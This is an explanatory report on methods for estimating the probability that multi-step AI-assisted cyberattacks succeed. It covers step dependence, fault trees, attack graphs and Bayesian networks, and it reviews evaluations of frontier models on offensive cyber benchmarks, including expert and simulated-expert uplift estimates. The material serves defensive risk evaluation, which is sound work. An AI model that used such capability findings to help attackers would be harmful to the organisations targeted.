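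The single factor in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* also fitted some benchmarks better than others. It left about 11% of the variation unexplained on the GPQA Diamond science questions, 30% on Terminal Bench, which tests command-line work, and 41% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions.

Results on individual questions are less orderly. *JE-IRT* (Yao, Jarvis and colleagues, 2025) examined 112 models on ten benchmarks. On two mathematics benchmarks, stronger models routinely missed questions that weaker ones had solved, so the models did not form a Guttman scale, in which a stronger model correctly answers every question that a weaker one does. Across the ten benchmarks, models with higher overall ability did little or no better on many questions, and did worse on some. Lucky guesses could explain part of this on multiple-choice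 tests, but GSM8K, one of the two mathematics benchmarks, requires a worked answer.

Models also differ in how consistently their accuracy falls as questions get harder. In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025), a study of medical benchmarks, the accuracy of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model fell steadily from 73.1% on the easiest questions to 2.6% on the hardest. OpenAI's codex-mini did better on the second-easiest group (98.1%) than on the easiest (88.5%).

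The order may be wrong if it comes from human experience. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that in one subject, over 90% of models solved 32.2% of the third of questions that people found hardest. Researchers call such uneven abilities jagged. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar.

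Cyber tests show the same unevenness. In tests by Rodriguez and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved one of the 12 challenges that experts had rated hard but only four of the eight rated easy. If the ratings formed a strict scale of difficulty, a model that solved a hard challenge would also have solved all eight easy ones.

Given these results, it is unsafe to assume that a model can complete a pathway just because it passed the step that people consider hardest. Evaluators can check this assumption by measuring how often all the other steps succeed on the targets where the hardest step succeeded. Multiplying the ceiling by that share, which is the second factor in the formula above, gives an estimate of whole-pathway success.

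### Improvements the rule does not register

The weakest-link estimate changes only when the lowest probability does. If a new model raised each of the first four steps in the running example to 0.99, the independent product would rise from 0.194 to 0.48, but the weakest-link estimate would stay at 0.5. A developer who tracked only the lowest score would miss that the chance of a successful attack had more than doubled.

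The weakest-link rule can also understate the effect of improving the weakest step. Raising step 5 from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the independent product by 80%. The weakest-link estimate rises by only 20%, to 0.6, because step 4 then has the lowest score.

The economist Michael Kremer modelled production in a way that avoids this problem in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although the shuttle's other parts had worked. Leaving out capital, Kremer's formula for a product that takes n tasks is

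expected output = n × B × q1 × q2 × … × qn

Here B is the output per worker if everyone performs perfectly, and each q measures how well a worker performs one task. One very bad worker can ruin the product, as in the weakest-link rule, but better work on any other task still raises output.

In this formula, the gain from improving one task depends on how well the others go. Adding 0.1 to step 5 of the running example raises the independent product by 0.039. If the first four steps were at 0.99, the same improvement would raise it by 0.096. Kremer used this property to explain why highly skilled workers tend to work together. For attacks, it implies that a tool that improves one step adds more successes for a group that is already good at the other steps than for a group that is bad at them.

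Kremer's formula assumes that workers' mistakes are independent, so it has the same weakness as the independent product when the same targets tend to be hard at several steps. Suppose a new model always succeeds at persistence, step 3. The independent product rises by 25%, and the weakest-link estimate does not change. In the example with easy and hard targets, the probability of completing the whole pathway rises by about 6%, because most successes are on easy targets, where persistence already worked 95% of the time.

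### Why the lowest measured score is too low

Evaluators can only estimate each step's probability of success, and the lowest of several measured scores tends to fall below the lowest true probability. Suppose five steps each have a true success rate of 0.6, and evaluators test each on ten independent tasks. Some steps will score above 0.6 by luck and others below, so the lowest of the five scores will be 0.42 on average.

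To calculate this, let X be the number of successes on one step. The expected lowest number of successes is the sum, for k from 1 to 10, of the chance that all five steps have at least k:

expected lowest score = (1/10) × [P(X ≥ 1)⁵ + P(X ≥ 2)⁵ + … + P(X ≥ 10)⁵] = 0.42

The lowest score is below 0.6 in about 90% of such evaluations. Adding steps increases the bias. With twenty steps at 0.6, the expected lowest score is 0.31, even though the true minimum is still 0.6. Testing each step on more tasks reduces the bias. With five steps and 100 tasks per step, the expected lowest score is about 0.54.

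If the errors in the step scores are independent, they don't bias the independent product, but they do make the lowest score too low on average. In the running example with ten runs per step, the product still averages 0.194, but the lowest score averages 0.45 instead of 0.5. This bias remains even when the steps form a perfect Guttman scale, where the true minimum equals the pathway's success rate.

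This matters most when evaluators want a ceiling, because they cannot safely rule anything out with an estimate that usually falls below the true minimum. They can remove the selection bias by using the first results only to choose a step, then testing that step again and discarding its original score. Choosing the wrong step matters little, because the true probability of success at any necessary step is a ceiling for the pathway. Evaluators should still report an upper confidence limit to allow for ordinary sampling error.

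### Bottlenecks measured by cost

Google DeepMind's cyberattack framework also concentrates on the difficult parts of an attack, but it defines them by the resources they take. Rodriguez and colleagues call a phase a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the resources for the whole attack, so one attack can have several. They look for bottlenecks where AI could greatly reduce the resources needed, since this is where it would help attackers most.

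To find the bottlenecks, the researchers asked ten offensive security experts at Google about thirteen major attacks since 2010. Each expert took two attacks and estimated the working days and expenses that a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each phase without AI. Weaponization, the preparation of the attack's tools, was a bottleneck in nine cases and averaged 36% of the total cost. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and averaged 19%. Because the sample is small, a single case can dominate an average. The final phase cost $525,000 on average with the 2020 SolarWinds attack included and $16,500 without it.

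The lowest step score shows where the AI system is most likely to fail, whereas the cost approach looks for the step where AI would save an attacker the most work. These can be different steps. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection but only 6.25% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. The weakest-link rule would use only the 6.25%. Rodriguez and colleagues highlighted the model's relative strength at evasion, because an attacker can use AI for that step and exploit vulnerabilities by other means.

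Unlike probabilities, costs add up across steps, so if AI made weaponization free, the average attack would still cost 64% as much as before. In an early version of the framework, Rodriguez and colleagues suggested combining the savings with weighted averages, where the weights could reflect how common or critical each attack or phase is. Such an average responds to improvements that a minimum misses, but it can be high even when one necessary phase remains impossible. Neither the costs nor their average gives the probability that an attack succeeds. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities partly because a cost estimate has to convert time, money and knowledge into one unit, though they accept that costs may give a simpler picture of how much AI helps.

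Which approach is more informative depends on the actor. A state agency can assign its own staff to a phase that the AI system cannot do, so the savings on other phases matter. A novice with no one to ask for help may be unable to finish, even if an expert could do that phase in a day. The survey's figures are for an expert, so they are of little use for predicting where a novice would get stuck.

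A third definition of a bottleneck uses the effort that the AI system expends. In *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026) gave six models intrusion tasks in a simulated company network with no active defenders. They scored each subtask by how far a model's use of tokens, retries and time exceeded the average for all the models that attempted it. This score can show that a model struggled before it succeeded, which a pass rate would not show. But a subtask that takes equal effort from every model scores zero, and one that no model reaches gets no score. In the harder scenario, no model reached the last three of the ten subtasks.

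## What do fault trees add, and where does the independence assumption return?

A fault tree can represent alternative routes to an outcome, which a simple product of step probabilities cannot. The usual calculation still treats the tree's basic events as independent. When some targets are easier than others at every step, this assumption makes the estimate too low where an attacker must succeed at several steps, and too high where any one of several options is enough.

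### Gates, cut sets and attack trees

Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised fault trees in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. An analyst starts with the failure of interest, called the top event, and works down through its possible causes to basic events whose probabilities are easier to estimate. If the events feeding an AND gate are independent, the chance that all of them occur is the product of their probabilities. For an OR gate, the formula is

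P(at least one occurs) = 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − pn)

This multiplies the chances that each event does not occur and subtracts the result from 1.

An event tree instead works forwards from an initiating event, such as a burst pipe in a reactor, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. Nuclear analysts often use the two together, with an event tree to lay out the possible sequences and a fault tree to estimate the chance that each safety system fails.

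A cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one of them would prevent the top event. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps that share a power supply, and either pump can provide enough cooling by itself. One minimal cut set for losing the cooling is the failure of both pumps, and the other is the failure of the power supply alone. Listing the cut sets shows that a single fault can disable both pumps.

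In an attack tree, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, the top event is the attacker's success and the basic events are successes at individual steps. An analyst can convert a tree of attack failures into a tree of successes by replacing each event with its opposite and swapping the AND and OR gates. The running example fails if any of its five steps fails, so its failure tree has one OR gate and five minimal cut sets, each containing one failed step. Its attack tree has one AND gate and one minimal set of successes, which contains all five steps.

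### A second option for the last step

Suppose the attacker in the running example has a second method for completing step 5 and can try both. Like the first, it works on 85% of easy targets and 15% of hard ones. Within each group, the two methods succeed or fail independently.

| | Easy target | Hard target | True average | Assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either option alone | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
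| At least one option works | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Whole pathway, one option | 0.727 | 0.019 | 0.373 | 0.194 |
| Whole pathway, both options | 0.836 | 0.035 | 0.435 | 0.292 |

Assuming independence makes the estimated probability for the OR gate too high, because if the first option fails on a target, the second will probably fail too. It makes the estimate for the AND gate too low because, as explained earlier, attempts that reach the late steps are mostly on easy targets. The AND gate's error is larger here, so the estimate for the whole pathway is still too low. But the assumption exaggerates the benefit of the second option, implying that it raises the pathway probability by 50% when the true increase is 17%.

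An analyst can also mistakenly treat the two complete routes as independent. Each route has an independent product of 0.194, and combining the two through an OR gate gives 0.351. This is higher than the table's 0.292 because the routes share steps 1 to 4, so an attacker who fails at one of those steps fails on both routes.

If the inputs to a single gate are associated, in the sense defined by Esary, Proschan and Walkup, a calculation that assumes independence can't be too high for an AND gate or too low for an OR gate. In a tree with both kinds of gate, the estimate can be too high or too low. For four complete routes that share only the target, each with the running example's probabilities, the independent estimate is slightly too high, as it was for four attempts on one target (0.58 instead of 0.53).

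Options that suit different targets have the opposite effect on an OR gate. If the second option worked on 15% of easy targets and 85% of hard ones, at least one option would work 87% of the time, well above the 75% expected under independence. But the pathway probability would be 0.427, slightly lower than with two similar options, because few attempts on hard targets reach step 5.

An OR gate also assumes that the attacker can try the second option after the first fails. If a failed try alerts the defenders and ends the attempt, the attacker has to pick one option. In the table's example, the pathway probability would then stay at 0.373 even with the second option available.

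### How nuclear engineers handle common causes

Safety systems in nuclear plants rely on backups, so engineers worry most about a common cause that disables several at once. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, describe a technician who calibrates three instruments with the same test equipment. If the technician had an independent 1% chance of getting each one wrong, all three would be wrong one time in a million. But a mistake in setting up the equipment would affect all three, and Swain and Guttmann put the chance of that mistake at 1%. They also assume a 90% chance that the technician becomes suspicious when a second instrument seems to need adjusting, and then discovers the error. All three therefore end up wrong about one time in 1,000.

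That problem came from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*, which used event trees and fault trees to estimate the risk of accidents at American nuclear power plants. For human errors classed as moderately dependent, the study took the geometric mean of the joint probability if the errors were independent and the joint probability if one error always led to the other. For two errors with a 1% chance each, those probabilities are 0.0001 and 0.01, and their geometric mean is 0.001.

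For the running example, the same compromise gives an estimate of 0.31, the geometric mean of the independent product (0.194) and the weakest-link ceiling (0.5). The true value is 0.373. The method is simple and its estimate stays between the two extremes, but it uses no evidence about how closely the steps are related.

In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed event trees and fault trees as methods but could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. It concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. It listed inadequate treatment of common causes among the reasons the probabilities might be too low. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979.

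Engineers still use a simple common-cause model that Karl Fleming proposed in the mid-1970s. It assumes that a fraction β of a component's failures come from causes that disable its backup too. If each of two identical components fails with probability Q,

P(both fail) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With Q at 0.001 and β at 0.1, the chance of losing both is about 1 in 10,000. If the failures were independent, it would be 1 in a million. Analysts estimate β from plant records by counting how many past failures affected more than one component. They also have to allow for common causes early in the analysis, because software often discards cut sets with very small probabilities, and wrongly assuming independence can make an important cut set look negligible.

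### Why formulas for rare failures transfer badly

These methods were built for components that rarely fail, and some of their shortcuts depend on that. Analysts often estimate the probability of a top event by adding the probabilities of its minimal cut sets. For two independent cut sets at 0.001 each, the sum is 0.002 and the exact answer is 0.001999. In the running example, the failure probabilities of the five steps add up to 1.3, which is impossible for a probability.

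The beta-factor formula can also give an impossible result. Suppose two steps each succeed 90% of the time and an analyst sets β at 0.1 to represent successes with a shared cause. The formula gives a 0.746 chance that both succeed. A shared cause of success should raise the estimate above the independent product of 0.81, but this estimate is below even the Fréchet lower bound of 0.80.

The formula fails because it ignores the overlap between shared and separate causes, meaning attempts in which both occur. This overlap is negligible when both are rare. To account for it, suppose the shared cause makes both steps succeed in 9% of attempts. In the other 91%, each step must succeed independently about 89% of the time to keep its overall success rate at 0.9. The chance that both succeed is then 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.89², or about 0.811.

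Even the corrected version describes target difficulty poorly. In the beta-factor model, a common cause affects every component whenever it occurs, whereas an easy target only improves the attacker's chances. In the running example, step 1 still succeeds on 80% of hard targets.

Wrongly assuming independence also causes a larger error when the events are rare. If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 times, complete dependence makes losing both 1,000 times as likely as independence would. If two attack steps each succeed half the time, complete dependence only doubles the chance that both succeed. In an attack pathway, large errors come mainly from modest ones accumulating over several steps.

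### Dependence levels for human error

Swain and Guttmann's handbook sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which works for common events as well as rare ones. The analyst first estimates the chance of success, p, for each task in isolation, then judges how strongly the task depends on the one before it, using five levels from zero to complete. Each level has a formula for the chance of success given success at the previous task.

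| Level of dependence | Chance of success after a success | Estimate for the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.194 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.215 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.256 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 0.462 |
| Complete | 1 | 0.900 |

The first step keeps its own probability, 0.9, and the formulas apply to the other four. For high dependence, this gives

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.462

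The true value for easy and hard targets, 0.373, lies between the moderate and high estimates. An evaluator with only the step scores would not know which level to pick. The handbook advises choosing a level based on how close the two tasks are in time and place, how closely their functions are related, and how similar the people are, and using the higher level when in doubt. Here, following that advice for an attack pathway leads to an overestimate.

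Swain and Guttmann illustrate the levels of dependence with a person checking their own tax return. Adding a column of figures again immediately, in the same direction, has high dependence on the first attempt, while adding it in the opposite direction has low dependence. If the person waits a day, the second calculation is nearly independent. But if an instruction on the form is ambiguous, the person will probably misread it the same way again, however long they wait.

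The low, moderate and high formulas move the probability about 5%, 15% and 50% of the way from its original value to 1. Swain and Guttmann first considered an even spacing of 25%, 50% and 75%, but found the jump from zero to low dependence too large for rare errors. They called the values they chose interim. They noted that the level of dependence makes little difference when every task must succeed, because most tasks in a nuclear plant succeed at least 99% of the time. The level matters much more for attack steps with success probabilities of 0.5 or 0.6.

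The handbook reports that dependence between tasks has opposite effects, as it does for AND and OR gates. For three tasks with error rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05, moving from low to high dependence lowers the chance of at least one error from about 0.06 to 0.036, but raises the chance that all three go wrong from about 6 in a million to 3 in 10,000.

In a mixed system, the error rates affect whether dependence raises or lowers the chance of failure. Swain and Guttmann consider a worker who resets three valves after maintenance. The system needs the third valve and at least one of the other two. With a 1% error rate for each valve, high dependence raises the chance of system failure from 0.011 to 0.014. With a 5% error rate for the third valve, it lowers the chance from 0.051 to 0.038.

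The last figure, a 3.8% failure rate for the system, can't be right if the worker gets the third valve wrong 5% of the time on average, because an error on that valve is enough to make the system fail. The calculation makes sense only if 5% is the error rate for the task in isolation and doing the earlier tasks correctly makes the worker better at this one. Shared difficulty, by contrast, changes which attempts succeed together without changing each step's average success rate.

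*Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) shows more generally that the formulas can break the laws of probability when two events have different probabilities. In its example, the first event has a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.04, so the second can occur in at most 0.04/0.7, or 5.7%, of the cases where the first does. Even THERP's formula for low dependence puts that share at 8.8%.

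The running example has the same problem. Complete dependence gives 0.9, far above the ceiling of 0.5. Using the high-dependence formulas for both successes and failures implies that step 5 succeeds in 61% of all attempts, although its average is 50%. The order of the steps also changes the result, since working backwards from step 5 to step 1 gives 0.325 instead of 0.462.

Herberger and Boring's alternative sets high dependence halfway between independence and the strongest dependence that the two probabilities allow. If we apply this to the running example, treating success at all earlier steps as the first event, the estimate is 0.38. Their intermediate level, a quarter of the way up, gives 0.29. These estimates can't exceed the ceiling, but they still depend on the order of the steps, and someone still has to judge which level applies. It is a coincidence that 0.38 is so close to the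 true value.

A newer model from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) identifies the specific cognitive failures that could link two actions, rather than relying only on general similarities between them. An equivalent for attacks would specify what two steps share, such as a programming skill or a poorly monitored network, before assigning a number.

### Attack routes that share steps

Computer security researchers have met the same problem in attack graphs, which map the routes an attacker could take through a network. In *Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks using attack graphs*, Homer, Zhang and colleagues (2013) assign each step the probability that it succeeds if its preconditions are met. From these probabilities, they calculate how likely an attacker who tries every route is to gain a particular kind of access.

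In one example, the attacker must first succeed at a step with a 0.5 chance, and then at any one of five other steps, each also with a 0.5 chance. The correct probability of overall success is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 0.48. Treating the five routes as independent gives 1 − 0.75⁵ = 0.76, because it in effect allows the attacker five separate tries at the first step. Homer and colleagues avoid this error by finding the points that routes have in common, calculating the probability of success for each possible outcome at those points, and averaging. The easy-and-hard example uses the same approach, with target type as the common point.

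The combined figures can help a network administrator decide what to fix. In a small invented network, the attacker had a 0.47 chance of compromising the database server. Fixing the flaw in the web server reduced this only to 0.43, but fixing the flaw in the staff workstations reduced it to 0.12.

Accounting for common points on the map was not enough when the method was applied to real machines at Kansas State University. One server had 67 known flaws in four programs, 62 of them in a single web browser, and another had four flaws in two programs. The method gave them similar probabilities of compromise, 0.99 and 0.89. The system administrator objected that an attacker who lacks the skill to exploit a program gains little from finding more flaws in it.

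Homer and colleagues then added a shared event for each program, so that an attacker who could exploit one of its flaws could exploit them all. The estimates became 0.98 and 0.73, which matched the administrators' intuition better. Shared skill also affects a chain of steps. If an attacker has a 0.6 chance of exploiting a flaw and must exploit it on two machines, the chance of succeeding on both is close to 0.6, whereas multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.36.

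The evidence for the correction is limited because the researchers compared the results with expert opinion, not with a record of attacks. Assuming complete dependence within a program also probably goes too far. The administrator still thought both estimates were too high, because most of the flaws were in programs that people rarely open on a server. The model had assumed a 0.8 chance that someone would open them, and a better rule for combining steps can't correct that input.

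Homer, Ou and Schmidt argue in *A Sound and Practical Approach to Quantifying Security Risk in Enterprise Networks* that rough inputs can still support useful comparisons, because an administrator may not care about the difference between 30% and 35% but will notice the difference between 30% and 90%. This argument holds only if the rule for combining scores preserves large differences, and the first calculation for the two university servers hid one.

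### When an adversary chooses the branch

Unlike a pump that fails, an attacker can look for the weakest defence. This difference was the basis of a central objection in the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a review of how the department estimated the risk from 28 biological agents. The department's event tree included terrorists' decisions and used experts' probabilities for each one. The council's committee argued that for such complex problems the probability of an adversary's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input".

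Suppose an attacker can take either of two routes, each with a 0.5 chance of success, and past attackers have used them equally often. If the defender cuts the chance of success on the first route to 0.1, an event tree with fixed 50:50 branches predicts that the overall chance of success will fall from 0.5 to 0.3. But an attacker who notices the change will take the second route and still have a 0.5 chance of success. Some AI cyber risk models have a CHOICE rule for such decisions, alongside AND and OR.

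The committee recommended adding models in which terrorists observe defences and pursue their own goals. It suggested, for example, a three-stage model in which the defender invests, the attacker responds, and the defender then reacts with whatever those investments provided. It also wanted to drop the part of the tree on repeated attacks, because a first attack would change all the assumptions behind the second. It advised against using the assessment for decisions until the department had corrected the faults in it.

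The department had asked experts for a range of possible probabilities at each branch. The committee also objected to this, saying that using the average of each range would give the same results. That is true if the uncertainties at different branches are unrelated. But if experts are unsure about a group's skill, and skill affects several branches, multiplying the averages gives too low a figure, as in the earlier example of a system that might be strong or weak.

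The department disputed the review. Its technical response included a poll of specialists in risk and decision analysis and a survey of earlier work that had applied probabilities to intelligent adversaries. One argument for event trees is that experts can account for an adversary's goals when they supply the probabilities. The committee had accepted that this was possible, but only if the experts considered everything that would influence the adversary's decision, including the defences in place, which it called a daunting task. The experts would also have to revise their figures each time the defences changed.

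The objection applies only to the attacker's decisions. Whether a chosen technique works on a given target is still a matter of chance to the analyst, and tests can measure how often it works. The objection matters for evaluators of AI systems because a new system can change which route is best. Suppose attackers have always used a route that works 50% of the time because the alternative worked only 20% of the time. If an AI system raises the alternative's success rate to 80%, a tree with branch probabilities taken from past attacks will still give 50%, but attackers who recognise the improvement will switch and succeed 80% of the time.

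## What can a Bayesian network represent that a product cannot?

A Bayesian network can represent a cause that several steps share, such as a badly defended target, and use success at early steps to revise the estimates for later ones. Multiplying average step probabilities leaves out this dependence between steps. But the network needs more numbers than separate tests of each step provide, and in the most detailed study of AI-assisted cyberattacks so far, most of the numbers come from expert judgement.

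### A hidden node for the target

The simplest network for the running example has a node for target difficulty, with an arrow to each of the five steps. The node is hidden, so evaluators have to infer difficulty from results.

Every node has a conditional probability table, which lists the probabilities of the node's states for each combination of states of the nodes that point to it. No node points to target difficulty, so its table needs only the 0.5 chance that the target is easy. The table for step 4 has two entries, a 0.9 chance of success on an easy target and a 0.3 chance on a hard one. The other steps use the same figures as before for easy and hard targets.

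Suppose an attempt has succeeded at the first three steps. Bayes' rule gives

P(easy | three successes) = (0.5 × 1.00 × 1.00 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 1.00 × 1.00 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.65) = 0.475 / 0.683 = 0.70

The chance of success at step 4 is then 0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.72, up from 0.60. Updating again for step 5 and multiplying the five probabilities gives 0.373, the correct pathway probability.

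The same network can also update its estimates after a failure. If the attempt fails at step 4 after three successes, the chance that the target is easy drops to 0.25, and a second try at that step has a 0.45 chance of working.

An analyst can also use the network to estimate the effect of a defence. If defenders turned half of the easy targets into hard ones, the pathway probability would fall from 0.373 to 0.196, a cut of just under half. Multiplying the step averages would give a fall from 0.194 to 0.077, or 60%. The product therefore overstates the proportional reduction in risk, although it understates the risk both before and after the defence.

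### A scale of skill

Skill can be a hidden node too, with a whole scale of values instead of two states. Each step then needs a curve that relates skill to success. Psychologists developed such curves for exam questions and call them item-response models. A common version is

P(step i succeeds | skill θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−aᵢ(θ − bᵢ)))

Here bᵢ is the step's difficulty and aᵢ sets how sharply success rises with skill. Setting every aᵢ to 1 gives the Rasch model. For the running example, that model predicted the independent product when skill was known, but the result changes when skill varies.

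Suppose a quarter of actors have a skill of −2, half have 0 and a quarter have 2. The difficulties below reproduce the usual step averages.

| Step | Difficulty | Low skill | Middle skill | High skill | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconnaissance | −2.90 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| 2. Initial access | −2.90 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| 3. Persistence | −1.91 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.8 |
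| 4. Movement through the network | −0.57 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.6 |
| 5. Action on the objective | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| Whole pathway | | 0.006 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.324 |

The pathway probability of 0.324 is again well above the independent product of 0.194. It would fall towards that product if actors differed less in skill, and it would approach the weakest-link estimate of 0.5 if skill varied smoothly and the curves were very steep. The item-response model can therefore give any value between these two estimates, and an analyst has to decide from evidence where in that range a pathway lies.

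A single skill scale may be too simple. If an AI system writes excellent code but is bad at deceiving people, the network needs at least two skill nodes, each with arrows to the steps that use that skill. It also needs arrows for the direct effects of one step on another. For example, a success at step 2 that attracts attention could lead to an "alert" node that lowers the chance of success at step 4.

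### How many numbers a network needs

In an unrestricted network, every step has an arrow from each earlier step. The table for step 1 has one entry, the table for step 2 has two, and each later table is twice as long as the one before, so five steps need 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 numbers.

| Structure | 5 steps | 14 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 5 | 14 |
| Rasch curves, with one number for the spread of skill | 6 | 15 |
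| One hidden node with two states | 11 | 29 |
| Arrows from every earlier step | 31 | 16,383 |

The chain rule calculates the pathway probability from only one entry in each of the unrestricted network's tables, the probability that the step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. The other entries matter for questions such as how likely a retry is to work after a failure.

The network with a hidden node has eleven numbers, far fewer than the unrestricted network, but the averages for the five steps cannot determine them all. Halving the difference between easy and hard targets at every step would leave the averages unchanged but lower the pathway probability from 0.373 to 0.238. To tell these cases apart, evaluators need results for several steps on the same targets. Two steps are too few because their joint results give three independent frequencies, and the network for two steps has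 five numbers. Three steps give seven frequencies for seven numbers, which is usually just enough if the model is right.

### From a benchmark score to one step

Evaluators rarely have joint results like these, so some risk modellers ask experts what a benchmark score implies for a real attack. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this on a single step in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They described a criminal group attacking a large American company and asked how likely the group was to create and deploy working malware if the earlier steps had succeeded. Professional forecasters had put the chance without AI at 25%.

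The experts considered five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles. The fastest human teams had solved these tasks in between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if it used an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder. Their answers implied a 30–35% chance with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve nearly everything in the benchmark.

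This evidence is thin. Seven experts completed the two-hour workshop, and the researchers dropped two who had misunderstood the question. The other five had worked in two separate discussion groups. For the fourth task, the three experts in one group gave final estimates of 55%, 60% and 60%, while both experts in the other gave 33%. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve such puzzles would help them greatly. The second thought that real malware work involves many connected problems, which isolated puzzles do not test. Because the experts in each group discussed the question before giving their final estimates, the five estimates are closer to two independent opinions than to five.

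Disagreements of this size compound along a pathway. If one group's estimates were 1.8 times the other's at each of five steps, its estimate for the whole pathway would be about 19 times the other's.

The order of the tasks by difficulty was also doubtful. One expert lowered their estimate from 45% to 40% for a puzzle that had taken people three times as long as the previous one, because it seemed more tedious and less creative. Others were inclined to raise their estimate each time simply because they knew the tasks were getting harder.

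### SaferAI's nine attack models

In December 2025, SaferAI extended the approach to whole attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The researchers built nine models, each for one kind of attacker, target and method. Each model calculates an expected yearly loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

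The researchers took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as initial access and lateral movement. A tactic became a step only if failing at it would ruin the attack. Experts gave one probability for each tactic, which covered every use of it during the attack. The researchers considered drawing a detailed attack tree of a typical network instead, but they had too little data on specific networks and would have needed too many expert estimates.

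These models sometimes gave reconnaissance a 100% chance of success, on the grounds that an attack would not start without it. Reconnaissance can still be good or bad, and the researchers expected its quality to affect the probabilities of later steps. A hidden node could represent that quality as a shared cause, but in these models experts had to allow for it separately at each step.

Some tactics split into specific techniques, which the models combine by one of three rules. AND requires every technique to work. OR requires at least one to work and lets the attacker try them all. CHOICE lets the attacker try only one, which must work. The OR formula treats the techniques as independent, so the probability it gives tends to be too high when they fail on the same targets.

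The models use benchmark results to measure an AI system's ability. The researchers chose two of 24 cyber benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench is a set of 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people to report them. Each benchmark is a node whose state is the hardest task the AI system can solve, with arrows to the steps for which it seemed most relevant. The models therefore use an observed score in place of a hidden skill node. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (manipulating people), so estimates for steps that rely on it are extrapolated from technical skill.

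SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts estimated values for only one of the nine models, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized firm. That model alone required 50 sets of estimates per expert, because it had ten factors, each with five levels of AI ability. For the other eight models, the researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

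Each expert, human or simulated, gave a best guess and a range for every factor. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each answer and combined them by Monte Carlo sampling, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each repetition picks one expert and draws every factor from that expert's distributions, so a generally optimistic expert's answers stay together. If one expert gives two steps 0.9 each and another gives them 0.5 each, averaging the experts' separate products gives 0.53, while multiplying their average answers gives 0.49.

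The method samples each factor separately, so it does not link an individual expert's doubts across steps. For example, an expert may be unsure whether AI models are useful to criminals at all, which would affect every step. The method will therefore tend to understate the uncertainty about the whole attack.

### What the nine models found

SaferAI compared attackers who had no useful AI with attackers using the best AI models of October 2025, when the top scores were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The table shows the direction of the change in each model. The attacker levels come from the research organisation RAND's scale, which runs from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (the most capable states).

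| Attack | Attacker level | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | 1 | Higher | Higher |
| Data theft with bought passwords | 2 | No improvement | Higher |
| Stealing passwords to sell | 2 | Higher | Higher |
| Flooding a service with traffic | 3 | Higher | Higher |
| Ransomware, small or medium firm | 3 | Higher | Higher |
| Ransomware, large firm | 3 | Higher | Lower |
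| Sabotage of small infrastructure | 4 | Higher | Higher |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure | 4 | Higher | Higher |
| Espionage | 5 | No improvement | Lower |

Expected loss increased most for phishing. There was no consistent pattern by attacker level, so the models do not support a general claim that AI helps weak attackers more than strong ones. Among the tactics, AI helped most with gaining initial access, running malicious code and causing the final damage, though this varied widely between models.

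The two falls in expected loss are probably partly an artefact of the ranges the simulated experts gave. The experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but they also tended to give narrower and more symmetric ranges than those in the no-AI estimates, which had long upper tails. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even when the best guess stays the same.

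SaferAI also modelled AI systems that could solve every task in both benchmarks, and expected losses were higher in all its models than with October 2025 AI. This setting is probably closer to the best current AI systems, since GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every run in 2026.

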